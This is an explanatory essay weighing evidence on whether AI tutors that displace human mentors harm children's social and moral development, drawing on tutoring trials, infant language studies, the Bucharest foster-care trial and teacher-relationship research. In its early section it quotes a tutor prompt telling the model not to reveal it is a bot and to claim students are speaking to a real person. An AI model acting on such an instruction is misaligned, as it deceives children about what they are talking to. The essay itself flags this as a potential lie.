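# Whether AI tutors that displace human mentors undermine children's social and moral development

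## What does it mean for an AI tutor to displace a human mentor?

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches a learner one to one through dialogue. Most AI tutors now run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a vast amount of text to produce fitting replies in ordinary language. Adak, Hazra and colleagues note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) that such programs, including Khanmigo from the American non-profit Khan Academy, already reach millions of students.

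Children also learn from human mentors, meaning any adult who teaches, guides or looks out for a child over time, such as a parent, teacher, tutor, coach or volunteer. These adults explain fractions, notice a bad mood, break up quarrels and expect apologies. The worry is that AI tutors will take time and trust away from them, and that children's social and moral development will suffer. Social development is growth in the ability to understand, trust and cooperate with other people and to repair quarrels with them. Moral development is growth in judging right and wrong, caring about it and acting on it. One can grow without the other, since a skilled bully may understand other children very well.

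### How a session runs

Suppose a ten-year-old named Nadia types that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the tops and added the bottoms. Instead of correcting her, the program asks whether 2/5 is more or less than a half. She thinks about it and types that it is less. The program points out that she started with a half and added something, and asks whether the total can be smaller than what she started with. She sees that it can't. The program then asks how many equal pieces she could cut the whole into so that a half and a third are each a whole number of pieces. She tries six, gets 3/6 + 2/6, and works out for herself that the answer is 5/6.

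For each reply, the tutoring platform sends a language model written instructions, the problem and the child's answer, and the model drafts the next message. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (McKee, Groot and colleagues, 2025) includes the full instructions used with 13- to 15-year-olds on Eedi, a British mathematics platform. The model was to write short, friendly messages, ask one question at a time, address the misconception behind the student's wrong answer and never give the solution away. The instructions also contained the line "Do not let students know you are a bot" and a stock reply reminding rude students that they were speaking to a real person. In that study, a qualified teacher read every draft and could change it before it was sent, and the students knew beforehand that their tutors might use AI. The reminder was therefore at least half true, but it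 would be a lie to the child if no teacher were involved.

In older tutoring software, experts wrote a hint by hand for each error they could foresee, and a student who made an unforeseen error got little help. Some later systems drew on past students' work instead. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Hint Factory, which merged earlier students' solutions to a logic problem into one map of steps and then suggested the step most likely to lead to a finished proof. It could offer a correct next step more than 80 per cent of the time. But it needed a stock of earlier solutions, and where students can solve a problem in thousands of ways, as in programming, the map lacks many of the possible steps. A language model needs no such stock and can answer whatever a child types, including a remark about a friend who has stopped speaking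 to her. The older software could not compete with an adult for that kind of conversation, so the question of whether AI tutors undermine children's social development has become pressing only with the newer programs.

In AI safety research, an alignment target is the standard that an AI system's behaviour should conform to, such as the user's wishes, a test score or the child's interests. These targets can conflict over a single message. If Nadia types "just tell me the answer", a program aligned with her momentary wishes will tell her. Adak and colleagues observe that a model trained to be correct will also usually give the full solution, while a good tutor often holds it back. Of these targets, only the child's interests, broadly understood, might include whether she still talks to her teacher.

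### Replacing, adding and assisting

The same AI tutor can replace an adult's time with a child, as when a school ends its contract with a human tutor and gives the children tablets. It can add to that time, as when a child practises with it on an evening when nobody would have helped her. Or it can assist the adult, who goes on teaching while the program suggests what to ask next. *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026), a brief from the National Student Support Accelerator at Stanford, sorts tutoring by "relational intensity", meaning the depth and consistency of the human connection between student and tutor. Human-led tutoring ranks highest, followed by a child working with the program while a person watches and steps in, and then a child working with the program alone. There is less evidence on the forms of tutoring with less human contact.

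Here, an AI tutor displaces a human mentor when it causes a child to have less contact with human mentors than the child otherwise would. It supplements human mentoring when it leaves that contact unchanged. Screen time alone cannot distinguish the two. For example, two children may each spend an hour a week with the same tutor, but if one would otherwise have spent that hour with a teacher and the other watching videos, only the first has lost time with a mentor.

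Alpha School, a network of 46 private schools in the United States, shows how hard it can be to tell whether an AI tutor has displaced a mentor. In *Can AI Teach a Day's Lessons in Two Hours?*, Krudy and Miller report that its students cover core subjects in two hours a day with AI-supported software, and that adults called "guides", whose job is to motivate students, replace traditional teachers. The software has taken over much of the instruction, but co-founder MacKenzie Price holds that this gives children more time for human connection. If she is right, Alpha has displaced teaching without displacing mentors. Checking her claim would require knowing how much time children spend with adults and what happens in that time, which test scores don't measure.

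### Four claims that must all hold

The worry about displacement is best taken apart into four claims:

1. The AI tutor reduces the child's contact with human mentors.
2. That contact carries something that social or moral development needs.
3. The machine does not supply it.
4. The child does not get it elsewhere.

Suppose Nadia's school used to pay a tutor, Mr Adeyemi, to see her for half an hour twice a week. He taught her fractions, but he also asked about the friend she had fallen out with, and once he sent her back to apologise. The school then replaces him with an AI tutor that covers only mathematics, and her mother works evenings. All four claims hold in this case, and Nadia has lost something she needed.

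In each of the following cases, the argument from displacement no longer shows that the tutor has harmed her. If the school keeps Mr Adeyemi and has him run a small project group while the program drills her on fractions, she sees as much of him as before, and the first claim fails. If he was bored and just handed out worksheets and looked at his phone, she loses at most some arithmetic when he goes, and the second claim fails. The fourth claim fails if a grandmother downstairs or a football coach asks her the same questions and expects the same apology.

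The third claim is the hardest to judge. If the program responds to her remark about the friend, asks what happened and helps her plan what to say, it supplies part of what Mr Adeyemi gave. How large a part depends on whether an apology rehearsed with a machine does as much for her as one that an adult she respects was expecting, and common sense is a poor guide to that.

Each claim is also a matter of degree. As a rough model, the net loss is the contact lost, times the share of its value that the program fails to supply, times the share of the remainder that other people fail to make up. If Nadia loses 60 minutes a week, the program supplies a quarter of what those minutes gave her, and her grandmother makes up half of the rest, her net loss is 60 × 0.75 × 0.5, or 22.5 minutes' worth of mentoring a week. The loss is zero if any factor is zero, so the same product could harm one child and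 not her classmate. The model treats minutes as interchangeable, which they surely are not, because half an hour with a trusted adult can be worth more than a week with an indifferent one.

The chain leaves out harms that displacement does not cause. A child might pick up rude habits from a program, or come to expect flattery, even if she sees her parents as much as before.

### How researchers test such claims

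The randomised trial is the strongest common test of cause and effect. Researchers randomly assign children to different treatments and compare them afterwards. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them is more likely to come from the treatment than from, say, keener children having chosen the tutor.

McKee and colleagues, who worked for Google and Eedi, ran such a trial with 165 students in five schools. Students were randomly assigned to receive one of two kinds of help after a wrong answer: 91 got a hint written in advance for that error, and 74 entered a live chat. Each chat session was then randomly assigned to either a teacher alone or the AI model supervised by a teacher. On the second attempt at the same question, 65.4 per cent of the students with hints succeeded, compared with 91.2 per cent of those who chatted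 with a teacher and 93.0 per cent of those who chatted with the supervised model. On the first question of the next topic, the success rate was 66.2 per cent after chats with the supervised model and 60.7 per cent after chats with a teacher. This difference is uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.4 points in the teachers' favour to 12.4 in the model's.

The trial's design limits what it can show about displacement. Its outcomes were answers to mathematics questions, and a teacher supervised every AI message. Students in the chat group also switched between the two kinds of session, so the trial could not measure how months with only one kind would affect a child.

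To compare studies that use different tests, researchers convert results into an effect size in standard deviations, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of the scores. On a test with a spread of 15 points, a gain of 4.5 points is an effect of 0.3. The SCALE Initiative's *Homework Helper or AI Tutor?* gives the average effect of tutoring on school achievement, based on evidence from human tutors, as 0.29 to 0.37. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size moves a child from the middle of a group past another 11 to 14 of every 100 children. No comparable figure exists for an AI tutor's effect on a child's friendships, and few people are looking for one. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) cites a review of more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI, in which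 only about 5 per cent of the research dealt with how relationships and attachments form.

### A substitute for care, a complement, or better than nothing

With so little direct evidence, people rely on their view of what adults give children. Some see the AI tutor as a substitute for care. In *AI Can Read to Our Children. That Doesn't Mean It Should* (2026), Tapp Jaksa describes a "lullaby crisis", in which machines take over the small acts of attention through which children form bonds. She accepts that tutoring software can help an overburdened classroom, but fears that adults will come to expect less of themselves. Punya Mishra, in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), written for Education International, the world federation of teachers' unions, objects to the view that teaching is the transfer of information. His example is a single personal memory of his fourth-grade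 science teacher in New Delhi, who changed how he saw himself by noticing his interest in science and taking the trouble to tell his mother.

Grindal (2026), in *With AI, children risk learning to be human from a machine*, argues that young children learn patience and repair through friction with people who refuse them and misunderstand them, and that a companion that never does either would deprive them of practice. Grindal is writing about companion programs for the very young, and the argument fits tutors less well, because a tutor that withholds answers is constantly refusing the child something. In the Eedi trial, 44.3 per cent of the teachers' edits to the AI's messages adjusted the pace, largely because its questions went on after students had lost patience. The tutor provided enough friction, but it had no feelings to hurt. Shah and Murphy-Reuter see this as the difference from a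 human partner, since a conversational program may disagree with a child but never needs comforting.

The second camp accepts much of this but still supports AI tutors. Ying Xu, a Harvard researcher who builds conversational programs for children, makes this case in the Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Different but complementary*. In her studies, young children whose smart speaker paused during a story to ask questions understood it better than children who only listened. In some settings they gained as much as they did from a human partner, but they talked more and steered the conversation more with people. Xu therefore wants programs that make clear they are programs and that involve parents. Kim Normand Dorbin, co-founder of a student well-being platform, proposes a similar division of work in Education Week (2026), with AI offering practice in social skills while adults create safety and emotional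 connection. This camp largely accepts the second and third claims, and its case depends on the first being false. It is right only where families and schools keep the adults in place, which no software feature can guarantee.

The third camp starts with children who have nobody to ask. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, has promised every student an affordable personal tutor. In *AI Tutors* (2024), Bailey and Warner disagree about that promise. Bailey argues that AI spreads expertise as books and the internet spread information, while Warner dismisses the excitement as hype. The need is clear, since UNESCO expects the world to require another 44 million teachers by 2030, a figure quoted in Korchevskyi's *Every child will get AI. Not every child will get a teacher* (2026). Western University's *AI and the Pedagogical Relationship* acknowledges that even a child with a good teacher may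 be too embarrassed to ask her a question, and a program may then be the best place to ask it. In these cases an AI tutor displaces no human contact, but offering one doesn't guarantee that it helps. Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) describes a trial in which many students never logged on.

Korchevskyi, who founded a network of schools in Ukraine, draws the opposite lesson from the same shortage. He expects that every child will soon have an AI tutor and that only those whose parents can pay will have a human teacher. He and Khan disagree about what the program should be compared with. It looks generous compared with having no teacher at all, but it may not compared with the teacher whom the same money might have hired. By the definition above, a district that would have hired two tutors next year but buys software instead has displaced them, even though no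 child had met them yet.

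## What do young children get from caregivers besides information?

If adults gave children nothing but information, a program that gave the same information at the right moment would do just as well, and the second claim in the argument from displacement would fail. Psychologists have tested this most directly with babies and toddlers. A nine-month-old in an English-speaking home has heard no Mandarin, so researchers can control how much she hears, who speaks it, and whether that person is in the room.

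### Attachment, turn-taking and signals to learn

In the 1950s, the British psychiatrist John Bowlby began to set out attachment theory. He held that babies are born inclined to form a tie to a few particular adults and to seek them out when frightened, tired or ill, because a baby alone would once have been easy prey. His colleague Mary Ainsworth described how this tie helps a child learn. A toddler in a strange room stays near her father at first, then goes to look at a box of toys, glances back, and returns if something alarms her. He comforts her and she goes off again. Ainsworth called such an adult a secure base. A child who can count on comfort feels safe enough to explore, which is how children that age learn about most things.

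Ainsworth designed a laboratory session of about twenty minutes, the Strange Situation, to compare how one-year-olds respond when a parent twice leaves them in an unfamiliar playroom and comes back. She looked mainly at the reunions. Babies she classed as secure went to their mothers, calmed down and returned to the toys, while others turned away, or clung and stayed angry. Ainsworth had also watched the families at home, where the mothers of secure babies had responded more promptly and appropriately to crying and other signals. This correlation doesn't establish that responsive mothering makes babies secure, because an easy baby may also make a mother more responsive. Attachment theory concerns the few people a small child relies on for safety, and an adult who teaches her fractions twice a week is seldom one of them. The theory therefore gives little reason to fear the loss of a tutor,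 but more reason to worry about a talking toy that regularly stands in for a toddler's parents.

Much early learning happens in small exchanges, which the Center on the Developing Child at Harvard calls "serve and return". A baby points at a dog and babbles. Her grandmother looks where she is pointing and says that yes, it's a dog, and he's soaking wet. The baby laughs or points again, and her grandmother responds again. These replies are called contingent responses because they depend on what the baby has just done and are timed to it. The baby hears the word "dog" while she is looking at the dog and wants to know about it. *Motherese in Interaction*, a systematic review of the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies, describes a loop in which each partner's response can stimulate the other to respond more. There is some evidence that the loop matters later on. Babies who were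 more in step with their caregivers at 12 months had better language at three, according to research cited in *A scoping review of interaction dynamics in minimally verbal autistic individuals*. The babies' own traits may explain part of this link, since a lively baby is easier to talk to.

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed a theory of teaching called natural pedagogy. Suppose an adult catches a baby's eye, says her name in a sing-song voice, and then looks at a garlic press and squeezes it. On this theory, the eye contact and the name signal to the baby that a lesson is coming for her, and the adult's gaze then shows her what it is about. She takes what she sees as a fact about garlic presses in general, not just something this adult happened to do. This lets her learn from one demonstration what she could hardly work out alone. *How relevant is social interaction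 in second language learning?* draws on this idea and adds that adults adapt to the child by dwelling on the parts that matter.

Children seem to sort information by whether it is worth having. Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018), in *Let's Chat*, describe an experiment in which preschoolers learned a new toy's name if they heard that the toy came from a shop downtown and was for local children, but not if they heard that it came from a faraway country and was special to children there. Adults can also mark information as relevant without addressing the child directly. *Third Party Social Interaction and Word Learning from Video* reports that 64 toddlers were more likely to learn a new word when they watched a speaker tell it to another adult than when the speaker told it to them, both in person and on video. So the theory of natural pedagogy is at best incomplete, and a child may learn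 a good deal from adults who are talking to each other.

### A live speaker against a recording

Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of all the world's languages, but between six and twelve months they lose much of this ability for languages they don't hear. Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tested whether hearing Mandarin could reverse the loss in American babies, and whether the speaker had to be present in person.

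In the first experiment, 32 nine-month-olds were randomly assigned to hear either Mandarin or English. They came to twelve 25-minute sessions over four weeks, five hours in all. Native speakers read to them from children's books and played with them, often looking them in the eye and using their names. In a second experiment, another 32 nine-month-olds were exposed to the same Mandarin speakers, books and toys on DVD. Half of these babies got picture and sound, and half got only the sound. The speakers on the DVD looked into the camera, so they seemed to be looking at the baby.

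Afterwards each baby listened to a repeating Mandarin consonant. If she turned her head when it changed to a similar one, a toy bear beat a drum or a toy monkey played the cymbals. English does not contrast the two consonants, and a baby who could not hear the change would score about 50 per cent.

| What the babies heard | Babies who finished | Average Mandarin syllables | Attention, from 1 to 5 | Score on the Mandarin contrast |
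|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin, live | 10 | 33,120 | 3.5 | 65.7% |
| English, live | 11 | 0 | 3.6 | 56.7% |
| Mandarin, video | 15 | about 50,000 | 2.8 | no better than the English group |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | about 50,000 | 1.5 | no better than the English group |

The babies who had met Mandarin speakers did as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard the language all their lives, and the effect showed no sign of fading for up to twelve days afterward. The recordings had no detectable effect, although they contained about 50 percent more syllables than the live sessions.

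This famous experiment was small, and 15 of the 64 babies dropped out. Kuhl and colleagues randomly assigned babies within each experiment but not between the live speakers and the recordings, so the widely quoted comparison is between two separately recruited groups. The babies also paid less attention to the DVDs than to the live speakers. That may explain part of the gap, though among babies given recordings, those who saw the speakers paid more attention than those who only heard them but learned no more. Some early learning does not require live interaction. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* cites one study in which babies regained their sensitivity to faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and another in which babies picked up foreign rhythms from a CD played at home.

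Kuhl and colleagues suggest that a live speaker holds a baby's attention and makes her want to learn, and that the speaker's gaze shows her which toy or picture the words refer to. Kuhl later proposed that the social brain acts as a gate for language learning, and *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* traces this idea. Songbirds offer a partial parallel. A young zebra finch learns its song from an adult it can see, or even while blindfolded if it can peck and groom the adult. But young birds also learn by pressing a key that plays the song. The key is not a companion, so active participation may be part of what helps them learn.

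### The person or the reply?

A person on a DVD is not in the room with the child and cannot respond. Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested these two differences separately in *Skype Me!* (*Child Development*, 2014). They randomly assigned three dozen two-year-olds to learn new verbs from a person in the room, a person on live video chat, or a recording of that person teaching another child, according to *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers' Ability to Learn Language* (2013), from the journal's publisher, the Society for Research in Child Development. The recording was as friendly as the live chat, but the smiles and pauses came at the wrong moments for the child watching.

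*Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how an experimenter taught children aged 24 to 30 months four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. In the test, a voice asked the child to find "meeping" while characters on one half of a screen did that action and characters on the other half did a different one. Children learned the verbs in person and over video chat, but not from a recording. *Blicking through video chats* (Roseberry, 2011), the dissertation behind this research, found that video chat worked as well as teaching in person.

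This result weakens the claim that only human company will do. The children on video chat saw a moving picture and heard a voice, without touch or a shared room, and they learned only when the picture and voice responded to what they had just done. A person gave those responses in this experiment, but the result doesn't show that a person has to. If contingent response is what helps children learn, a machine that responds contingently might supply part of what caregivers give. A recording can't, so the DVDs in the Mandarin experiment are a poor stand-in for an AI tutor.

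Troseth and colleagues give some reason to doubt that a timely reply is enough to teach a toddler a new word. They tested 176 toddlers, half about 24 months old and half about 30. The speaker was either in the room or on video, and she either responded to the child or followed a script, smiling whatever the child did. She looked into a bucket whose contents the child couldn't see and called the thing inside a "modi", while another toy lay in a clear bin. The child had to work out from her gaze which toy she meant, and later pick the real object. The 24-month-olds beat chance only when a responsive speaker was in the room. The 30-month-olds did so with either kind of speaker, as long as she was in the room. Neither age group reliably learned the word from video, even when the speaker used the child's name and waited for the child's attention.

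The finding for the younger children is weaker than it sounds, because the four conditions did not differ significantly. Out of four tries, these children averaged 2.64 correct with the responsive speaker in the room and 2.23 with her on video, and guessing would give 2. Among the older children, the speaker's presence made a reliable difference, but her responsiveness did not.

The two experiments also differed in how children learned and were tested. Roseberry's toddlers first played with the experimenter over the video link, heard each verb twelve times and took the test on a screen. Troseth's had no such introduction, heard the word four times and had to transfer it from a flat picture to a solid object. In earlier experiments that Troseth and colleagues review, two-year-olds followed directions from a person in the room about three times as often as from the same person on television,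 and five minutes of two-way chat beforehand removed the difference. Toddlers appear able to learn from a person on a screen once they have found out that the person can see them and is talking about the world around them.

An adult watching with them can help them find this out. In another study with the modi task, more children learned the word when a parent pointed out that the toys on the television were the same as those in the room. Troseth told Chalkbeat in 2019 that what this adult does matters far more than how well the person on the screen responds. *Reducing harm and promoting positive media use strategies* similarly says that educational videos for babies, such as the *Baby Einstein* series, seem to help only if babies watch them repeatedly and parents talk about what is on.

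Another baby can also help an infant learn, without explaining anything. UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) describes an experiment in which Sarah Roseberry Lytle, Adrian Garcia-Sierra and Patricia Kuhl randomly assigned 31 nine-month-olds to watch language videos alone or beside another baby. The babies started each video by touching the screen. The paired babies' brain responses showed more mature processing of the speech sounds, and babies did better the more often they had a new partner. The amount of viewing and the number of touches did not explain the difference. All of the babies had a screen that responded to their touch, so that simple response was not enough to replace a companion. Kuhl's explanation is that company raises babies' arousal, which helps them learn. The evidence is a brain measure in a small sample, and it would be a stretch to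 apply it to ten-year-olds using tablets.

The company that helps children learn may not even have to be real. In *Positive Peer Groups Support Preschoolers' Word Learning*, Breitfeld, Snoberger and Saffran (2026) showed 44 children aged three to five animated videos of a classroom on a tablet and then taught them new words. A positive group of cartoon peers helped the children learn the words.

An AI tutor resembles the video chat more than the DVD, because its next message depends on what the child has just typed. But a caregiver responds to more than words. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* lists glances, smiles, pointing and babbling among the cues that a conversation partner can adapt to, but that the faces in most screen experiments ignore. A tutor that only exchanges text with Nadia, the ten-year-old working on fractions, receives none of these cues, so it cannot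 tell when she is staring out of the window instead of answering. A program with a camera and a voice could do better, but only experiments with such programs can show whether children learn from them as they would from a person. Zero to Three, an American non-profit for infants and toddlers, sees little learning benefit in AI apps and smart toys before the age of three, according to its guidance *AI and Early Childhood Development*.

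Dana Suskind, a University of Chicago surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants and studies early language, thinks the danger of the new machines is how responsive they are. She told UChicago News that companies could pitch them to homes and schools as a "good enough replacement". Like Korchevskyi, she fears that human attention could become a luxury. Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) points out that parents who work several jobs can't always offer a childhood without AI.

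### Friction and repair

Like Grindal, Suskind argues in her book *Human Raised* (2026) that a responsive machine would leave out the friction of dealing with people. A father might misunderstand his daughter, or snap at her because he is tired. She is upset, but she also has to deal with his moods and needs. One of them apologises and they go back to what they were doing. After many such quarrels, she has learned that they can end, and something about how to end them. In *A Smarter Way to Think About AI and Kids*, Suskind therefore wants AI to strengthen the "messy, imperfect interactions" of family life rather than replace them.

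An AI program has no needs or feelings for a child to consider. Shah and Murphy-Reuter describe two young children playing with an AI-enabled stuffed toy they had named Gremmy. The closest it came to needing something was when its battery went flat and it told the five-year-old to find a charger. He went to search the house, but he didn't have to consider anyone's feelings. Zero to Three adds that time with a machine takes the place of time spent practising how to manage conflict or see another person's point of view.

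The argument is plausible, but there is much less evidence for it than there is on word learning. Suskind told Chicago magazine that "friction" is a catchall for a lot that we don't know. Kuhl could replace a speaker with a recording and keep the language the same, but no researcher could randomly assign some families to quarrel and make up more often, and families who are good at making up differ from others in many ways. Friction alone can't be what helps children, because a parent who shouts and never apologises provides a great deal of it. If anything here helps, it is more likely to be making up afterwards.

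Children sometimes learn better with less friction. The Hechinger Report mentions that the uses of AI Suskind finds promising include robots that listen to children read aloud, which children find less stressful than a human listener. A child who often stumbles over words may do better with a listener that can't get bored or disappointed.

The argument therefore covers only part of a tutor's job. If Nadia was rude to Mr Adeyemi, her old tutor, on Tuesday, he minded, and she had to face him again on Thursday. The program that replaced him doesn't mind. A company could make it act hurt, but Nadia would either see through the act and owe it nothing, or believe it, in which case the company would have deceived her. This doesn't show how much such moments contribute to a child's conscience. Nadia also has two brothers, so she is unlikely to lack quarrels at home, however her school teaches mathematics.

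### The Bucharest trial

The best experimental evidence on what happens when small children go without most of this care comes from Romania. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in April 2001 with 136 children, 22 months old on average, who lived in the city's six institutions for young children. *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care* describes many such institutions as having a few caregivers who looked after many children, kept them to a rigid schedule, left them alone for long periods and engaged with them very little.

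*Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* explains that the researchers recruited and trained foster families, then drew names from a hat to decide which half of the children would live with them. The other half stayed in "care as usual". Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison. The study remains the only randomised trial of foster care as an alternative to institutions.

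Foster care helped both the children's thinking and their temperament. *Early stress exposure* reports significantly better cognitive recovery among the fostered children, and tentative evidence that leaving the institution early was especially important. Twelve years on, the *Normalization* paper found that the electrical activity of fostered children's brains had become more normal. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* found that the fostered group was less irritable at 16.

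The researchers had promised not to interfere with the care-as-usual children, many of whom later moved to families. By about age 12, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*, children across the two groups had spent between 4 and 100 per cent of their lives in institutions. This overlap between the groups probably made the measured benefit of foster care smaller than the true one. Other problems could bias the results in either direction. Of the original 136 children, 89 took the language test at 18 covered in *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*. *Interventions that address institutional child maltreatment*, a map of the evidence in this field, rated each of six reports from the project as raising some concerns about bias.

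Even so, the trial shows beyond reasonable doubt that small children need something that the Romanian institutions did not give them. It can't show which part they needed, because foster mothers provided affection, conversation, play, comfort at night and the same caregiver every day, and the institutions had been short of all of these. The trial is also weak evidence against AI tutors, because it shows little about the effects of a small loss. Children in care as usual lacked a devoted adult at every hour of the day, in the years when the brain changes fastest. A schoolchild who gives up an hour a week with a human tutor loses that contact for under one per cent of her week, and she still goes home to her family.

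An hour can still matter. After five hours of play and picture books in Mandarin, American babies could hear a difference between Mandarin consonants that their English-only peers mostly missed. But those babies heard no other Mandarin. Nadia's hour with Mr Adeyemi would count for as much only if nobody else did for her what he did, and for a ten-year-old the evidence on that has to come from schools and mentoring programmes.

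## How much do teachers and mentors change how children turn out?

In 70 years of research, children who get on well with their teachers have tended to behave better, feel better and do somewhat better in their schoolwork. It is harder to establish how much of this the teachers cause, because nobody randomly assigns children to good or bad relationships with their teachers.

### Getting on with the teacher

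A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into an average. *Teacher-Student Relationships and Student Outcomes* (Emslander, Holzberger and colleagues, 2025) pooled 26 meta-analyses covering about 2.64 million pupils from pre-kindergarten to the end of high school. The results are correlations, which are 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect step.

Emslander's (2024) doctoral thesis, *An Exploration of Factors Driving School Success in Diverse Students*, contains an earlier version of the analysis, with 24 meta-analyses. The average correlation between a good teacher-student relationship and a good outcome was 0.25. It was 0.34 for appropriate behaviour, 0.27 for well-being and 0.19 for achievement, though chance could account for the differences between outcomes. A correlation of 0.25 means that about 6 per cent of the variation in students' outcomes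 (0.25 squared) is associated with how well they get on with their teachers, and the rest with other things.

The size of the correlation also depends on who fills in the questionnaires. Roorda, Koomen and colleagues (2011) pooled 99 studies in *The influence of affective teacher-student relationships on students' school engagement and achievement*. The correlation between the relationship and the pupil's engagement in school was 0.41 when the same person rated both, but 0.23 when different people did. A teacher who is fond of a pupil probably also overestimates how engaged the pupil is. Similarly, the correlation with achievement was 0.24 for grades, which teachers usually award, but only 0.07 for test scores.

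Bad relationships with teachers may matter more than good ones. In the few studies that measured engagement at least one school grade later, conflict with a teacher predicted low engagement (an average correlation of −0.32) more strongly than warmth predicted high engagement (0.20). These averages come from only four and five studies, and Emslander found no reliable difference in the larger pool. If the difference is real, some children would lose little when an AI tutor replaced a teacher they were in conflict with.

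Even when different people do the rating, the correlation may arise because teachers find well-behaved pupils easier to like. If a boy's shouting and hitting wear down his teacher's patience, his behaviour has caused the bad relationship. Or calm parents may have given a girl both her good manners and her ease with adults. Behaviour and relationships can also affect each other. *A Non-bipartite Propensity Score Analysis of the Effects of Teacher–Student Relationships* (Obsuth, Murray and colleagues, 2016) cites research in kindergartens where problem behaviour and relationships with teachers each predicted the other over a year.

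### Matching pupils in Zurich

Obsuth and colleagues tried to remove the head start that easy pupils have, using a study that had followed children in Zurich since first grade. One teacher there usually takes a class through grades 1 to 3 and another through grades 4 to 6, so most children get a new teacher at about ten. The researchers had 105 pieces of information on each child from ages seven to nine, supplied by the children, their parents and their teachers. These included earlier aggression and helpfulness, bullying, schoolwork, discipline at home and how well the child had got on with the previous teacher. The researchers used this information to estimate how good a relationship each child was likely to have with the new teacher. They then paired children with nearly the same estimate whose relationships had turned out differently.

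Suppose two boys were equally fidgety at eight, and their last teacher liked them about equally. One gets along well with the new teacher and the other doesn't. If the first boy now gets into fewer fights than the other, a difference in their earlier temperaments is less likely to explain it than if the two boys had been picked at random.

One analysis used teachers' ratings of the relationship and included 341 pairs. The teachers reported more prosocial behaviour, such as helping and sharing, in the child they felt closer to. The effect size (the average gap within pairs, divided by the spread of those gaps) was 0.37 at age ten, 0.29 at 11 and 0.24 at 12. It fell to 0.03 at 13, by which time the children had moved to secondary school and a different teacher was filling in the form. The children's own reports of their behaviour showed no difference at any age. Obsuth and colleagues suggest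 a halo effect, in which a teacher who likes a child rates everything about that child more kindly. The sudden drop when the teacher changed fits that explanation well.

The results look sturdier when pupils rated, at 11, how supportive and fair their teacher was. Across 254 matched pairs, pupils who thought better of their teacher reported less aggression than their matches, with an effect of 0.18 at 11, 0.23 at 13 and 0.21 at 15, years after they had left that teacher's class. Their teachers also saw less aggression in them at 11 and 12. A teacher's fondness is a weaker explanation for that result, because the relationship ratings came from the children rather than the teachers. *Teacher-Student Relationships in Childhood as a Protective Factor against Adolescent Delinquency*, a follow-up of the Zurich children, found fewer delinquent acts up to the age of 17 among those who had reported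 a better relationship at ten.

For helping and sharing, the pupils' own reports showed an effect of 0.22 standard deviations at age 11 and none by 13. So a good teacher probably makes a child somewhat less aggressive for several years, but the evidence that she makes him kinder is weaker and covers a shorter time. An effect of a fifth of a standard deviation is small, but two prevention programmes that the project tried on the same children had achieved very little, if anything.

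Matching can only account for differences the researchers measured. The pupils rated their teachers about a year and a half after meeting them, but the matching information stopped at age nine. If a boy calmed down at ten because he found better friends, he might then have got on better with his teacher, and the researchers would attribute his calmer behaviour to the teacher. The children with the worst behaviour were also more likely to be missing from the matched pairs, and they may be the ones for whom a good teacher matters most.

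### Teachers who change behaviour

Researchers can also compare teachers by how their students turn out. The economist Kirabo Jackson did this for ninth-graders, who are mostly 14 or 15, in *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018), using data on about 574,000 students in 872 public high schools in North Carolina. *The Full Measure of a Teacher* (2019) gives a plainer account of his work.

Jackson used a method called value-added, which predicts how each student will do from their earlier results and background. If a teacher's students regularly do better than predicted, the method attributes the difference to her. Jackson calculated value-added twice for each teacher, once for test scores and once for an index of behaviour that combined absences, suspensions, grades and whether the student moved up to tenth grade on time. To see how a teacher affected one year's students, he rated her on the students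 she had taught in other years, so that one unusually good class could not raise both her rating and the results it was compared with.

A teacher who was better than about 85 per cent of her colleagues at improving behaviour raised her students' chance of graduating on time by 1.46 percentage points, compared with an average teacher. A teacher who ranked as high at raising test scores increased that chance by 0.12 points. The two skills were only weakly related. Of the third of teachers who did most for behaviour, 58 per cent were above average at raising test scores, compared with about half if the skills were entirely unrelated.

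A school that replaced teachers with software and checked only test scores could therefore lose most of its teachers' effect on graduation without noticing. It would also struggle to identify the teachers worth keeping, because experience, certification and teachers' own exam results predicted their effect on test scores but not on behaviour.

Jackson's index is at best an indirect measure of moral development, though. A student can attend every lesson and hand in his homework while being cruel to a classmate. Because grades are part of the index, a teacher who marks generously would seem to improve behaviour, so Jackson warns against tying teachers' rewards to it without safeguards. The method also doesn't show what the better teachers did, and they may have been warm, strict or simply well organised.

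A more basic problem with using these numbers to judge displacement is that Jackson compares teachers with one another, not with having no teacher. If every teacher gave students the same essential benefit, his method would put its value at zero. Measuring that benefit would require a comparison with students who had no teacher.

### Mentors told not to tutor

Mentoring programmes come closer to that comparison, because they give some children a mentor and others none. Big Brothers Big Sisters, the largest such organisation in the United States, pairs vetted adult volunteers with children aged 6 to 18, mostly from poor single-parent homes. Each pair typically meets two to four times a month, for three or four hours, to go to films, cook or play sports. Caseworkers check on each pair every month during the first year. The programme costs about $4,000 to $6,000 per child.

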